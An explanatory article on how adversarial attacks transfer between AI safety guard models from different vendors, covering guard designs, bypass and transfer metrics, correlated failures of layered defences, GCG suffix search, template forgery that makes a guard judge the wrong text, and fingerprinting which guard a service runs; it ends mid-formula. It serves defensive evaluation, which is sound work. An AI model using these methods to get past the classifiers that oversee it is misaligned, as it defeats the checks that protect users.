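# Transfer of adversarial attacks across guard models from different vendors

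## Guard models and what it means for an attack to transfer

A guard model judges whether a prompt or a response breaks a safety policy. It runs separately from the chat model it protects, and the application uses its verdict, typically to block the text or let it through. Meta released Llama Guard, one of the most widely used open guards, in 2023. Two years later, *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten public guards from Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA, Alibaba and others.

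Guards are neural networks, and small changes to a text can make them return the wrong verdict. Deliberately searching for such changes is called an adversarial attack. Some deployers therefore run guards from two vendors, hoping that one will catch an attack tuned against the other. An attack transfers if it is prepared on one guard (the source guard) and also works on a different one (the target guard). Using two guards helps in this way only to the extent that attacks don't transfer.

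### Where a guard sits and what it receives

An input guard checks the user's message before the chat model sees it. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) notes that the application can respond to a flag by refusing the message, logging it, routing it elsewhere or escalating it for review. An output guard checks the chat model's answer, usually together with the question. Llama Guard 4 can do both jobs. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* tells developers to leave the answer out of the prompt when they check the user's message, and to include both the message and the answer when they check the answer.

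A guard that checks answers must give opposite labels to a refusal and a harmful answer, even when both follow the same prompt. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) credits WildGuard, a guard from the research institute Allen AI, with adding refusal detection as a separate output. Some output guards check the answer while it is still being written. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers score every token (a word or piece of a word) and stop generation once the estimate of harm crosses a threshold, whereas OpenAI returns moderation scores for a streamed answer only when the full answer is available. If the chat model works as an agent, the text its tools return also needs checking, and Microsoft lets customers scan these tool responses as well as the user's input.

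Most guards that are themselves language models receive a single prompt with several parts. The developer supplies a policy, which defines a violation, and a template, the fixed wording and labels that show where each part begins. The application then inserts the untrusted content. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, 2026) assumes an attacker who controls only that content. But according to Meta, the tags that divide Llama Guard's prompt are normal text, not special tokens, so a user's message can contain the same tags.

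### From a score to a verdict

Shieldstral, a guard built on Mistral AI's small Ministral model, is a convenient example of the arithmetic. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, turn every check into a yes/no question about the content, such as whether it promotes violence. The model computes a raw score for each token that could come next, and the guard keeps only the scores for "yes" and "no". It converts them into a number between 0 and 1:

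s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

The guard flags the content if s reaches a threshold, here 0.5. The value of s depends only on the gap between the two raw scores. A gap of 2 in favour of "yes" gives an s of about 0.88, and an attack succeeds once it pushes the gap below zero. If a deployer lowers the threshold to 0.1, the attacker has to push the gap below about −2.2, but the guard also flags more harmless text.

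Two guards set to the same threshold are not necessarily equally strict. Kanwat found that at a threshold of 0.5, the smallest version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard missed 10.7% of harmful test items and flagged 27.8% of harmless ones, while Google's ShieldGemma 2B missed 72.0% and flagged 2.8%. A guard can also rank texts well and still have a badly placed threshold. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard was the best on average at ranking harmful texts above harmless ones, yet its verdicts on two sets of prompts were worse than a rival guard's. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) argues for thresholds that developers can adjust, because applications differ in how much risk they tolerate.

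These differences matter because a guard that already misses most harmful requests will seem vulnerable to almost any attack. Kanwat therefore counts only flagged items, the harmful inputs that a guard catches without any attack. The bypass rate is the share of flagged items that the guard passes as safe under attack.

### The main designs in late 2026

The oldest design is a language model that its vendor has fine-tuned to recognise a fixed list of harms. Meta's latest is Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters. Its default list has fourteen categories, from violent crimes to the abuse of code interpreters, and the model answers "safe", or "unsafe" with the codes of the violated categories. Google DeepMind's ShieldGemma 2 is a 4-billion-parameter classifier for images. ShieldGemma 1 remains the version for text and comes in sizes of 2, 9 and 27 billion. WildGuard dates from 2024 and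 has 7 billion parameters. Qwen3Guard, from 2025, comes in sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion and has a middle label, "controversial", which the deployer can count as safe or unsafe.

Guards from different vendors sometimes share an underlying model. In the list of guards in *TRACE* (2026), NVIDIA's Nemotron guard and the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 both start from Llama 3.1, and YuFeng-XGuard, a 2026 guard, starts from Qwen 3, as Qwen3Guard does. But training data differ greatly between guards. WildGuard's developers used about 87,000 examples, while Qwen3Guard's used 1.19 million. The vendors' names are therefore a poor guide to how similar two guards are internally.

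Newer guards read a policy the developer writes. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reasons over the policy before it answers, while Shieldstral answers with a single token. On a test whose categories Calvi and colleagues designed separately from their training categories, gpt-oss-safeguard (20 billion parameters) reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false detections) of 94.1%, and Shieldstral (3 billion) reached 91.3%. *AdaGuard* (2026) extends the idea to agents. Its guard receives the user's rules and a record of the agent's actions, and returns the identifiers of the rules the agent broke. This design overlaps with the older one. Calvi and colleagues class ShieldGemma as adaptable, whereas Kanwat treats it as having a fixed list, and Meta allows developers to rewrite Llama Guard's category descriptions.

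Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* presents two small injection detectors, with 86 and 22 million parameters, that label a string "benign" or "malicious" without any policy or template. The "malicious" label is meant for jailbreaks, which are instructions intended to override a model's safety features, and for prompt injection, which is text in the material a model is processing that the model treats as part of its instructions or task. A plainly worded harmful request doesn't fit either category. The detectors read at most 512 tokens at a time, and Meta advises developers to split longer inputs and scan the pieces in parallel.

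Users can query hosted moderation services through the vendor's interface but can't see the model weights. Microsoft's Azure service Prompt Shields, like Prompt Guard, checks for attempts to manipulate a model, and the customer chooses whether a detection adds a note to the result or blocks the request. OpenAI's moderation endpoint checks for harmful content and returns an overall flag and a score for each category. OpenAI's *Moderations* lists both a dated model from September 2024 and a "latest" name. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the endpoint's model and warns that rules based on its scores may need recalibration. A bypass rate measured on the "latest" name can therefore go out of date without any visible change in the interface.

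Developers can also prompt a general-purpose model to act as the judge. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and three GLM models used this way with Jev, a typed decision model from TypeSafe AI. The developer defines questions in advance, each with a fixed set of answers, and Jev returns a probability for every answer rather than generating text. TypeSafe AI recommends sending a message to review when the probability of a listed hazard reaches 0.35 and blocking it at 0.70, or directing it to a support path if the hazard is self-harm. The comparison used Jev 1.13.0, the latest version at the time, which returned a decision in 0.7 seconds, while the general-purpose models took 4 to 24 seconds.

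All these designs can fill the same role in an application, and *BELLS-O* (2026) evaluates hosted services, open guards, injection detectors and general models side by side. But Prompt Guard 2 and OpenAI's endpoint, for example, check for different things. If the endpoint passes a harmless text that contains an injected instruction, no attack has transferred to it, because it isn't designed to detect injections.

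### What the attacker wants and what the attacker can see

An attacker must fool the guard and also get the chat model to understand and answer the altered text. Lv, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Gamma-Guard*, attacked guards directly with twelve methods, and every method cut Llama Guard 3's accuracy on one benchmark, BeaverTails, from 100% to 18% or less. They measured only the guard's accuracy in these tests, so we don't know whether a chat model would have understood the altered text or answered it.

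In a real deployment, the same input has to pass the guard and still work on the chat model, which is itself trained to refuse harmful requests. If there is an output guard, the answer has to pass that too. These demands can conflict. Heavy misspelling may make a request unreadable to both the guard and the chat model, and role-play that gets a chat model to comply is a type of attack that Prompt Shields is meant to detect. If 90% of attacked requests pass the guard and the chat model complies with 20% of those, the attacker gets an answer to 18%. Kanwat addresses part of this problem by requiring that the harmful request stay unedited and readable in the forwarded text, but still measures success at the guard.

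An attacker may also want the opposite error, a false alarm. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, caused guards to flag harmless images by making changes too faint for a person to notice. Anyone who downloaded such an image and used it in an ordinary request would have the request rejected. Li and colleagues describe a related aim, pushing so much ordinary traffic into human review that reviewers have less attention for the harmful cases. A bypass rate counts only harmful material that gets past a guard, so it does not measure the success of either attack.

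An attacker's methods depend on what they can see. With white-box access, they can see a guard's weights and gradients, which show how a small change in the input would move the score. Anyone who downloads an open guard has this access. With black-box access, they see only the guard's answers. Answers that include a score are much more useful than labels alone, because a score shows when a change has helped a little. Li and colleagues grade the attacker's knowledge more finely. Their weakest attacker sees only what the application does with a message, the next knows the questions put to the judge, and the strongest buys access to Jev, at $0.042 per million input tokens, and optimises offline.

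An attacker who faces a hidden guard can also prepare the attack on an accessible stand-in model, but the attack then works only if it transfers to the hidden guard. The attacker may also be able to identify the guard. Lv and colleagues cite earlier work, AP-Test, which automatically detects whether a service runs a particular guard.

### Kinds of attack and two senses of transfer

Optimised strings are token sequences, often meaningless, that an automated search finds and the attacker adds before or after the input as an adversarial prefix or suffix. Character and word edits keep the request but change its spelling or replace some of its words with near-synonyms. Readable templates place the request inside a framing, such as a role-play or a professional pretext, that would fit any other harmful request just as well. Injected tasks imitate the guard's own instructions or template. In the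 variant that Kanwat calls target rebinding, they make the guard grade a harmless text supplied by the attacker instead of the text it was meant to judge.

For each of these, "the attack transfers" can mean two things. Exact-text transfer means that the attacker sends the finished input unchanged to the target guard. The transfer rate measures this as the bypass rate on the target guard for an attack tuned only on the source guard. Method transfer means that the same procedure works on the target once the attacker has adapted it, e.g. by rerunning the search or copying the target's template.

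An attack method can transfer between guards much better than a specific attack text does, as Kanwat's results show. A short forgery of Shieldstral's question and document labels cleared all 75 flagged requests in one test. Forgeries with similar generic labels cleared at most 18.3% of flagged items on Qwen3Guard, but a longer one that imitated Qwen3Guard's whole task cleared 40 out of 40 in a small trial. A low transfer rate is therefore reassuring against attackers who reuse a text found elsewhere or cannot test inputs on the second guard. It is much weaker evidence of safety against an adaptive attacker, who knows which defences are in place and optimises against them, because that attacker needs only the method to transfer.

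## How transfer is measured and how the figures mislead

Suppose a researcher tunes attacks on one vendor's guard, applies them to 100 harmful prompts and sends the results to a second vendor's guard, which passes 55. If the second guard also passes 40 of the 100 prompts unaltered, and those 40 still pass under attack, the attack got only 15 more prompts through, out of the 60 that the guard catches without it. The transfer rate is therefore 15/60, or 25%, not the 55% that comes from counting every prompt that passed.

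### Which items to count

The 25%, like any bypass rate, counts only items the target guard flagged before the attack. Readers can't always calculate it from a paper's totals, because altering a prompt sometimes makes a guard catch something it used to miss. If the guard in the example catches 10 of its 40 original misses after the attack, then 25 of the 55 passes come from originally flagged items, and the transfer rate is 42%. If it catches all 40, the rate is 92%. In every case the guard misses 40% before the attack and 55% after it, so readers need the results for individual items to calculate the transfer rate.

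Researchers also disagree about whether an attack must fool the source model first. According to *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023), the most popular measure is the fooling rate, which counts only examples that already fool the source. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) also left out inputs that the source model got wrong before any attack. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) requires both models to be right on the original input and the source to be wrong on the altered one. Without these conditions, the figure would also depend on how accurate the two models are and how well the attack works on the source.

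Suppose the attack in the example fools the source guard on 30 of the 60 flagged items, including all 15 that pass the target. The transfer rate is 50% if counted over those 30 items and 25% if counted over all 60. Both rates are useful, because an attacker who sends every text succeeds on 25% of the flagged items, while one who sends only the texts that already fooled the source guard succeeds half the time. A paper has to state which rate it reports, since a stronger attack on the source can raise the 25% even if individual texts transfer no better than before.

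Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, altered texts to fool small toxicity classifiers and then gave the same texts to Llama Guard 2. Transfer was 8% to 15% on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, and 2% to 3% on Jigsaw, a set of Wikipedia comments. They call these rates negligible in their main results, but the rates cover harmless texts as well as toxic ones. On the toxic ToxiGen texts alone, transfer was 31% to 42%, which is not negligible. The Jigsaw rates were low for another reason. Llama Guard 2's policy doesn't cover ordinary rudeness, so it recognised only about 6.5% of the toxic comments before they were altered, and the attack had few correct detections to reverse.

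Furniturewala and Zubiaga contrast these figures with a white-box attack on Llama Guard 2 itself, which succeeded on 80% of 2,000 ToxiGen texts. But the guard classified only about 69% of unaltered ToxiGen texts correctly, so an attack could turn at most about 69% from right to wrong. The 80% therefore seems to include texts that the guard already misclassified, which makes the gap between direct attack and transfer look wider than it is. *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025) raises the same question because it counts every altered sample that passes, although Microsoft's Prompt Shields caught only 59% of the injections before any alteration.

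Some prompts in "harmful" test sets aren't harmful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a well-known set of 160 prompts on which chat models had attack success rates of 31% to 52% with no attack. One prompt asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one clearly did. A guard is right to pass a harmless prompt. Counting only flagged items removes most of these prompts too, provided the guard classifies them correctly.

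### How many tries, and who grades

An attack can also look stronger because the attacker had more tries. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another 31%. The first had 392 tries per request and needed only one success, while the second had one try. If each try works with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K, so even a 1% chance per try becomes 98% after 392 tries. When they sent unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, at a setting that makes the answers more random, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once.

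Other researchers make the test stricter by requiring an attack to work repeatedly. *The Great Pretender* (2026) shows that success rates can drop sharply as the number of evaluation runs rises from one to ten, because prompts that worked once by luck no longer count. An altered prompt that works half the time has a 99.9% chance of working at least once in ten runs, but only a 0.1% chance of working in all ten. Two papers could therefore report very different success rates for the same prompts, depending on which of these they count as success.

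Repeated runs matter less for a guard that always gives the same text the same score. But an attacker can still send many versions of one request. If a study counts a request as successful when any of 20 versions passes the target guard, its transfer rate isn't comparable with one based on a single version per request.

Studies that count an attack as successful only if the chat model gives a harmful answer also depend on a grader, usually another model, to decide whether the answer is harmful. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports average success rates of 68.3%, 20.0% or 26.8% for the same eight attacks on the same three models, depending on the grading procedure. A grader can also make one system look more vulnerable than another even if it is equally accurate on both. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each have a true attack success rate of 50%,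 and the grader is right 80% of the time on both. Because it makes different kinds of error on each, one system appears to fail 46% of the time and the other 60%. A plain bypass rate avoids this problem because it uses the guard's own verdict as the outcome.

### Three ways for two defences to fail together

A deployer with two guards mostly needs to know how often both fail. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, point out that researchers use this phrase for three different quantities:

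- **Separate attacks:** whether the same harmful requests get past each defence when the attacker targets each one separately, with a different text for each.
- **Shared inputs:** whether both defences fail on the same text.
- **The assembled stack:** what an attacker achieves by tuning texts against all the defences at once, as deployed.

Separate attacks are closest to method transfer, since the attacker adapts to each defence. Shared inputs correspond to exact-text transfer.

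None of these quantities puts a limit on the others. Suppose an attacker has ten harmful requests and works on two guards, A and B, separately, getting all ten requests past each guard but using different texts for each. When the attacker sends B the texts written for A, B may catch eight of them, so only two of these texts get past both guards. An attacker who tunes texts against both guards at once might get anywhere from two to all ten requests past both, depending on whether texts that work on both exist and whether the search finds them. If one layer of the stack rewrites the prompt before the next layer receives it, even the two texts that already worked may stop working.

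The discrepancy can also go the other way. Alotaibi and Ahmed measure shared weakness as a correlation, which is high when the defences fail on the same requests and near zero when failure of one doesn't help predict failure of the other. Suppose separate attacks beat defence A on every request but one, and defence B on every request but a different one. The correlation is about zero because each defence's results barely vary across requests. Yet A and B might miss exactly the same texts in an ordinary set that the attacker hasn't tuned.

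Reports on layered defences often confuse one quantity with another. Alotaibi and Ahmed admit that an earlier version of their work described defences as failing "on the same inputs" when they had tested each one on different inputs. This matters in practice because their assembled stacks usually let through more attacks than the separate tests predicted.

### Joint failure on the same text

If two guards read the same text and the application blocks it when either flags it, the attacker needs both to miss. Let p1 and p2 be the guards' miss rates and ρ the correlation between their misses. Then

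P(both miss) = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1 − p1)·p2(1 − p2))

This is the definition of correlation for yes/no outcomes, rearranged. Suppose each guard misses 20% of texts. If their misses are independent, ρ is 0 and both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If ρ is 0.5, the second term adds 0.5 × 0.16 = 8 percentage points, so both miss 12%. The second guard then catches only 40% of what the first one misses, whereas an independent guard would catch 80%. If ρ is 1, they miss the same 20%, so the second guard catches nothing that the first one misses.

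Both miss rates and the correlation in the formula must come from the same set of texts. Someone who tunes one attack against A and another against B can't calculate the joint failure rate from the two success rates, because the guards received different inputs.

A low ρ can also be misleading when one guard is much better than the other. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, gives the highest value that ρ can reach when p1 is the smaller miss rate:

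ρ_max = √( p1(1 − p2) / (p2(1 − p1)) )

If one guard misses 5% of texts and the other misses 50%, the correlation ρ between their misses can't exceed about 0.23. At that value, the weak guard misses everything the strong one misses, and the joint failure rate is 5%, the same as for the strong guard alone. A reader who saw only "correlation 0.23" might think the guards had largely different weaknesses.

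### A control with no defence

Two defences can fail on the same requests for reasons unrelated to the defences. Some requests are easy to get answered whatever the defence, and searches that start from the same pool of phrases tend to succeed on the same requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore measured how consistently an attack succeeds on the same requests when it is repeated.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model with weak safety training, using 100 harmful requests. The main attack was a genetic search, which keeps the best candidates from each round and recombines them. It placed fluent framing sentences before the request and favoured prompts that made the model likely to begin with a compliant answer. The attacker knew which safeguard was in use and tuned the prompts to get past it. Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the search three times against the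 model with no safeguard. The three runs succeeded on similar requests, with an average correlation of 0.620.

Without this control, the results for the safeguards would look like strong evidence of shared weaknesses. Excluding the guard model, the fifteen pairs of safeguards had correlations from 0.488 to 0.646. Five pairs exceeded the control's 0.620, but by at most 0.026, and the three estimates behind that figure ranged from 0.564 to 0.658. So no pair's failures were clearly more correlated than the successes of two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model. Much of the correlation came from the requests. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how easily each request succeeded against the unprotected model, the average correlation fell from 0.585 to 0.171.

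The safeguards are still correlated, at about 0.6, so a deployer who assumed they were independent would badly underestimate how often they fail together. Given the control, though, the correlation isn't evidence that two particular mechanisms share a flaw.

Pairs that included the guard model had correlations of only 0.014 to 0.110. The guard stopped nearly every attack, which left few failures to compare. The method is therefore least informative about the strongest safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge this limitation but do not solve it.

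### When high transfer only means weak targets

Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested the finished prompts from each search on every safeguard and on the unprotected model. The results form a transfer matrix. Each row is the search that produced the prompts, each column is the defence they were then tried on, and each entry is the share of 100 requests that got a harmful answer. These are some of its entries:

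| Prompts tuned against | Likelihood filter | Perturbation aggregator | Guard model | No defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.68 |
| Perturbation aggregator | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Guard model | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.78 |
| No defence | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.76 |

The likelihood filter blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability. The perturbation aggregator runs several slightly scrambled copies of the prompt and uses the majority answer.

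Across the full matrix, the defence being scored accounts for 97.7% of the variance in success rate, and the search that made the prompts accounts for 0.7%. Much of the defence's share comes from the difference between the guard model and the other defences, but without the guard model the figures are still 66.7% and 8.5%. Tuning a prompt against a particular defence gave almost no advantage on that defence. With the guard model still excluded, prompts had an average success rate of 0.717 on the defence they were tuned against and 0.695 on the others.

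The last column suggests that the likelihood filter's high entries aren't evidence that attacks transfer well between defences, because its results are identical to having no defence. It blocked none of the 800 prompts in the matrix and none of the 100 plain requests. Since it flagged nothing, its transfer rate over flagged items is undefined.

The column for one of the other safeguards looks similar but reflects real transfer. This safeguard is a probe, a small classifier that reads the chat model's internal activations at a middle layer. It blocked 89 of the 100 plain requests but only 30 of the 800 attacked prompts. Even if all 30 were versions of requests it had blocked in plain form, over 95% of the attacked versions of those requests got past it, and most of those had been tuned against other safeguards or none. The raw success rates don't distinguish this transfer from the filter's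 failure to block anything.

A high block rate can mislead as well. When Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the experiment on Llama 2, which refuses far more often, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts. Blocking them prevented almost no harmful answers, because Llama 2 would have refused nearly all of those prompts anyway.

A transfer matrix for image guards shows attacks that really are specific to one target. Shi and colleagues altered harmless images until a guard flagged them, then tried the same images on three other guards. Success was 75.6% to 85.9% on the guard they had attacked and 0.7% to 3.7% on the others. They attribute the gap to differences in the guards' vision encoders. Every guard was easy to fool with images made for it, so the targets' strength can't explain the low figures. To interpret a transfer matrix, readers therefore need both the results on each source guard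 and the results without an attack.

For a deployer choosing between vendors, the main limitation of Alotaibi and Ahmed's matrix is that their stack contained only one guard model, an 8-billion-parameter classifier. The other six safeguards were two filters on the surface of the text, two probes, a system prompt that encourages refusals, and the aggregator. The matrix therefore compares types of safeguard rather than vendors. Prompts tuned against a likelihood filter rarely got past the guard, but prompts tuned against another company's guard might get past it much more often. The guard's failure rate also depended on the attack method, rising from 3% to 19% against a second one.

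### Miss rates across vendors without an attacker

Yang measured correlations between models from different vendors, but without an attacker who adapts. The models were general-purpose LLMs prompted to judge actions proposed by an AI agent, and Yang tested them on 560 actions they should block. Two of the judges, both Claude models from Anthropic, each missed 10.5%. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same action about 1.1% of the time. The measured rate was 5.2%, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.43 by the formula above.

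To compare pairs with different miss rates, Yang converts each joint miss rate into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n = ln P(both miss) / ln g

Here g is the geometric mean of the two miss rates, √(p1·p2). Two independent judges give n = 2, and two equally accurate judges that always miss the same actions give n = 1. Pairs of Claude models had n between 1.22 and 1.32. When Yang paired a DeepSeek model with judges from Anthropic and OpenAI, n was 1.26 to 1.34, so mixing vendors made the judges' misses barely more independent. Pairing a judge with a set of fixed pattern-matching rules gave 1.86 to 2.09, close to independence. But the rules were a weak defence in an area they weren't written for, where they missed 53% of the harmful actions.

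Pairs of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with a Claude model scored somewhat higher than the Claude pairs, at 1.34 to 1.44. Yang doesn't treat this as a benefit of mixing vendors, partly because the GPT-5.5 verdicts came from an older collection with no record of the exact model version. GPT-5.5 also answered "review", which asks for a human decision, on 47 of the 560 actions. If "review" counts as a catch, GPT-5.5 missed 1.4% of the actions. If it counts as a miss, as it does in the scores above, the figure is 9.8%. Yang found that changing how "review" was counted reversed five of the study's conclusions. Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label creates the same ambiguity for guard models, so anyone reporting a transfer rate for a guard with a middle label should state how they counted that label.

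Correlations between models' errors on ordinary data may not hold under attack, and a change in the average correlation can be misleading. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) describes a pattern in panels of LLM judges in which the average correlation between errors falls, as if the judges had become more independent, while wrong majority verdicts become more common.

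## Strings optimised against one guard

An attacker with white-box access to a guard can calculate how each token of an input affects the verdict. Automated searches use this information to build an adversarial prefix or suffix, swapping tokens until the guard gives the wrong answer. An ordinary search uses only the source guard's scores, so it does not favour strings that transfer to another vendor's guard, but some of the strings it finds still transfer. Measured transfer rates range from under 1% to nearly 100%, depending on how closely the two models are related and on what the search optimises for.

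### How the search changes a verdict

A guard first converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and its gradients describe the effect of slight changes to those numbers. An attacker can make such slight changes to an image, because pixel values vary almost continuously, but text allows only whole-token swaps. The usual way round this is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a search method from 2023, which estimates the effect of every possible swap:

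change in loss ≈ (e_new − e_old) · ∇L

Here e_old and e_new are the embeddings of the current token and its replacement, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss, the quantity the search minimises. Against a guard like Shieldstral, an attacker hiding harmful text could use the raw score for "yes" minus that for "no" as the loss. An attacker who wants a false alarm would reverse the sign.

The estimate is reliable only for small changes, and replacing a token is usually a large one, so GCG uses it only to shortlist replacements for each position. It then runs the model on a sample of the resulting strings, keeps the one with the lowest actual loss and repeats. The shortlist is needed because a 20-token string and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allow two million single swaps, far too many to test at every step.

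Guards are in one respect easier to attack than chat models, because a string only has to change one word of a guard's output, whereas it has to make a chat model begin a compliant answer. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Peering Behind the Shield* that this also makes it hard to design a string specific to one guard.

Researchers can add other goals to the loss. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, searched for strings that cause false alarms. They began with an openly harmful prompt and favoured strings that were short and no longer resembled it in meaning. The resulting suffixes averaged about 40 characters. When each suffix was tested on many different harmless requests, Llama Guard 3 flagged 98.8% of the requests.

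### Two explanations of transfer

The main theories of transfer come from image classification. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that models trained on similar data learn similar predictive patterns, including fragile ones that people don't notice. With labels y of +1 or −1, they call a feature f useful if it correlates with the label:

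E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

The feature is robust if the correlation survives the worst change δ that the attacker is allowed to make:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A fragile feature helps a model on ordinary data, but an attacker can reverse it. If two models rely on the same fragile feature, reversing it fools both.

To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues altered small photographs from ten classes so that a classifier put each one in a chosen wrong class. They then labelled each photograph with that wrong class, so the whole set looked mislabelled to a person. A new classifier trained only on this set still got 63.3% of ordinary test images right when the wrong classes were random, and 43.7% when all photographs from the same true class were given the same wrong label. Guessing would give 10%. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns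 that also predict the classes of ordinary images.

They also trained five model designs on a set of this kind. The original classifier's adversarial images transferred more often to the designs that learned more from the set, as the theory predicts.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attack can also exploit errors peculiar to one model. The method searches for an image that fools a classifier f while ten other classifiers, f_1 to f_10, still get it right:

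loss = L(f, x, wrong class) + average of L(f_i, x, true class)

The images fooled f 98.6% of the time, but fooled a newly trained classifier outside the group only 0.8% of the time. The ordinary attack's success rates were 99.6% and 52.1%. All these classifiers had the same design and training data and differed only in their random starting points, so even two guards built and trained the same way could have separate weaknesses. When Nakkiran repeated the mislabelling experiment with the new images, accuracy on ordinary photographs was 2.5%, compared with 23.7% for the ordinary attack. The classifier trained on images that didn't transfer therefore learned almost nothing about the true classes.

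Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from predictive features, and that Nakkiran's result strengthened the link between such features and transfer. The two explanations are compatible because an ordinary search can use both kinds of weakness. How well the resulting attack transfers depends on how much it relies on each.

For text guards, the shared features probably include vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues banned a list of toxic words and repeated their search. Success on the first Llama Guard fell from 93.1% to 81.3%. On Llama Guard 3 it stayed at about 97%, but the strings grew from 30 to 49 characters. When allowed, the search uses words that any guard would treat as suspicious, but it often succeeds without them.

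A guard's peculiarities could come from its base model, its training examples or its tokeniser, which splits text into tokens. A second guard with a different tokeniser may split the same string into different tokens, producing a sequence the search did not cover. None of the experiments on guards below varies the tokeniser alone, so its share of the effect is unknown.

### The chat-model suffixes of 2023

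GCG became famous for suffixes that made chat models answer harmful requests. Zou and colleagues, who introduced it in 2023, called the suffixes "universal and transferable". *Robust Safety Classifier for Large Language Models* (2023) repeated the description that November and noted that the published code could attack several models at once. A search for suffixes that work on several models is likely to favour weaknesses the models share.

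Later results were uneven. In *GUARD* (2024), which is about a jailbreak method despite its title, GCG strings tuned on the chat model Vicuna-13B succeeded about 81% of the time on that model, 40.6% on LongChat-7B, 38.8% on Llama 2 7B and 23.2% on ChatGPT. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) found that readable jailbreak prompts tuned on Vicuna transferred better than GCG strings to every model tested except GPT-3.5.

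Some recent figures are much higher. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) reports GCG transfer rates of up to 88% from large chat models to small ones. But the targets with the highest rates had only 125 and 135 million parameters, and models that small may answer harmful requests regardless of the suffix. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (2025) also reports high success on other models, with a different gradient method. Two months later, *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) described suffix transfer as well established but said researchers still lacked a detailed understanding of when and why it happens.

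Too much optimisation may partly explain why these strings fail to transfer between models. *AnchorRep* (2026) tested whether a suffix tuned on one request works on another request to the same model. On Mistral-7B, suffixes from a search of just ten steps worked on another request 30% of the time. The most reusable suffix, at 93.1%, scored worse on its own request than many less reusable ones. The paper's hypothesis is that a long search fits the suffix to details of a single request. A long search might also fit a string to details of a single model, but this experiment didn't test that. On Llama 3 8B and Vicuna-7B, reuse across requests worked less than 1% of the time, so even this simpler kind of transfer varies greatly between models.

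Fine-tuning can also stop a suffix from working. In *Snare* (2026), suffixes tuned on a base model failed on a fine-tuned version of it. But that fine-tuning was a defence designed to mislead suffix searches, so the result doesn't show how well suffixes work after a vendor fine-tunes a base model into an ordinary guard.

### Prompts designed to fool one guard only

AP-Test, the method in *Peering Behind the Shield*, applies the same search to guards to identify which one a service is running. It uses harmless prompts that one guard wrongly flags and other guards pass. If the service refuses them, it is probably running that guard.

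Each prompt consists of an optimised prefix and a simple harmless question. The search starts with a candidate guard, the one whose presence the tester wants to check, and minimises a loss with three terms:

- **L1 = −ln P(unsafe)** falls as the candidate guard becomes more confident that the prompt is unsafe.
- **L2 = ln P(safe)** falls as the candidate guard gives less probability to "safe".
- **L3 = −ln(1 − S)** falls as a separate safety scorer gives the prompt a lower risk score S.

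The total loss is L1 + αL2 + βL3, where α and β are weights. L1 and L2 have the same aim, but adding L2 raised the share of prompts flagged by Llama Guard 3 from 72% to 84%. L3 makes the prompts specific. Like Nakkiran's loss, it has one term for fooling the chosen model and another for leaving other models unaffected. The scorer was a hate-speech detector, so the search didn't need access to the other guards.

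Yang and colleagues built prompts for four candidate guards, WildGuard and the first three versions of Llama Guard, and sent the prompts to simulated services based on Llama 3.1 or GPT-4o. Each chat model had one service with no guard and ten with a different guard each: the four candidates, two Aegis guards from NVIDIA, three sizes of ShieldGemma, and GPT-4o prompted to act as a guard. AP-Test identified input guards with an accuracy of 1.00 for each candidate on both chat models. To test output guards, Yang and colleagues asked the chat model to repeat the prompt so that the guard would receive it as an answer, and accuracy was again 1.00.

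Perfect accuracy doesn't mean that no prompt transferred. AP-Test compares r, the service's refusal rate, with r_t, the rate at which the candidate guard itself flags the prompts:

match score = (min(r, r_t) / r_t)²

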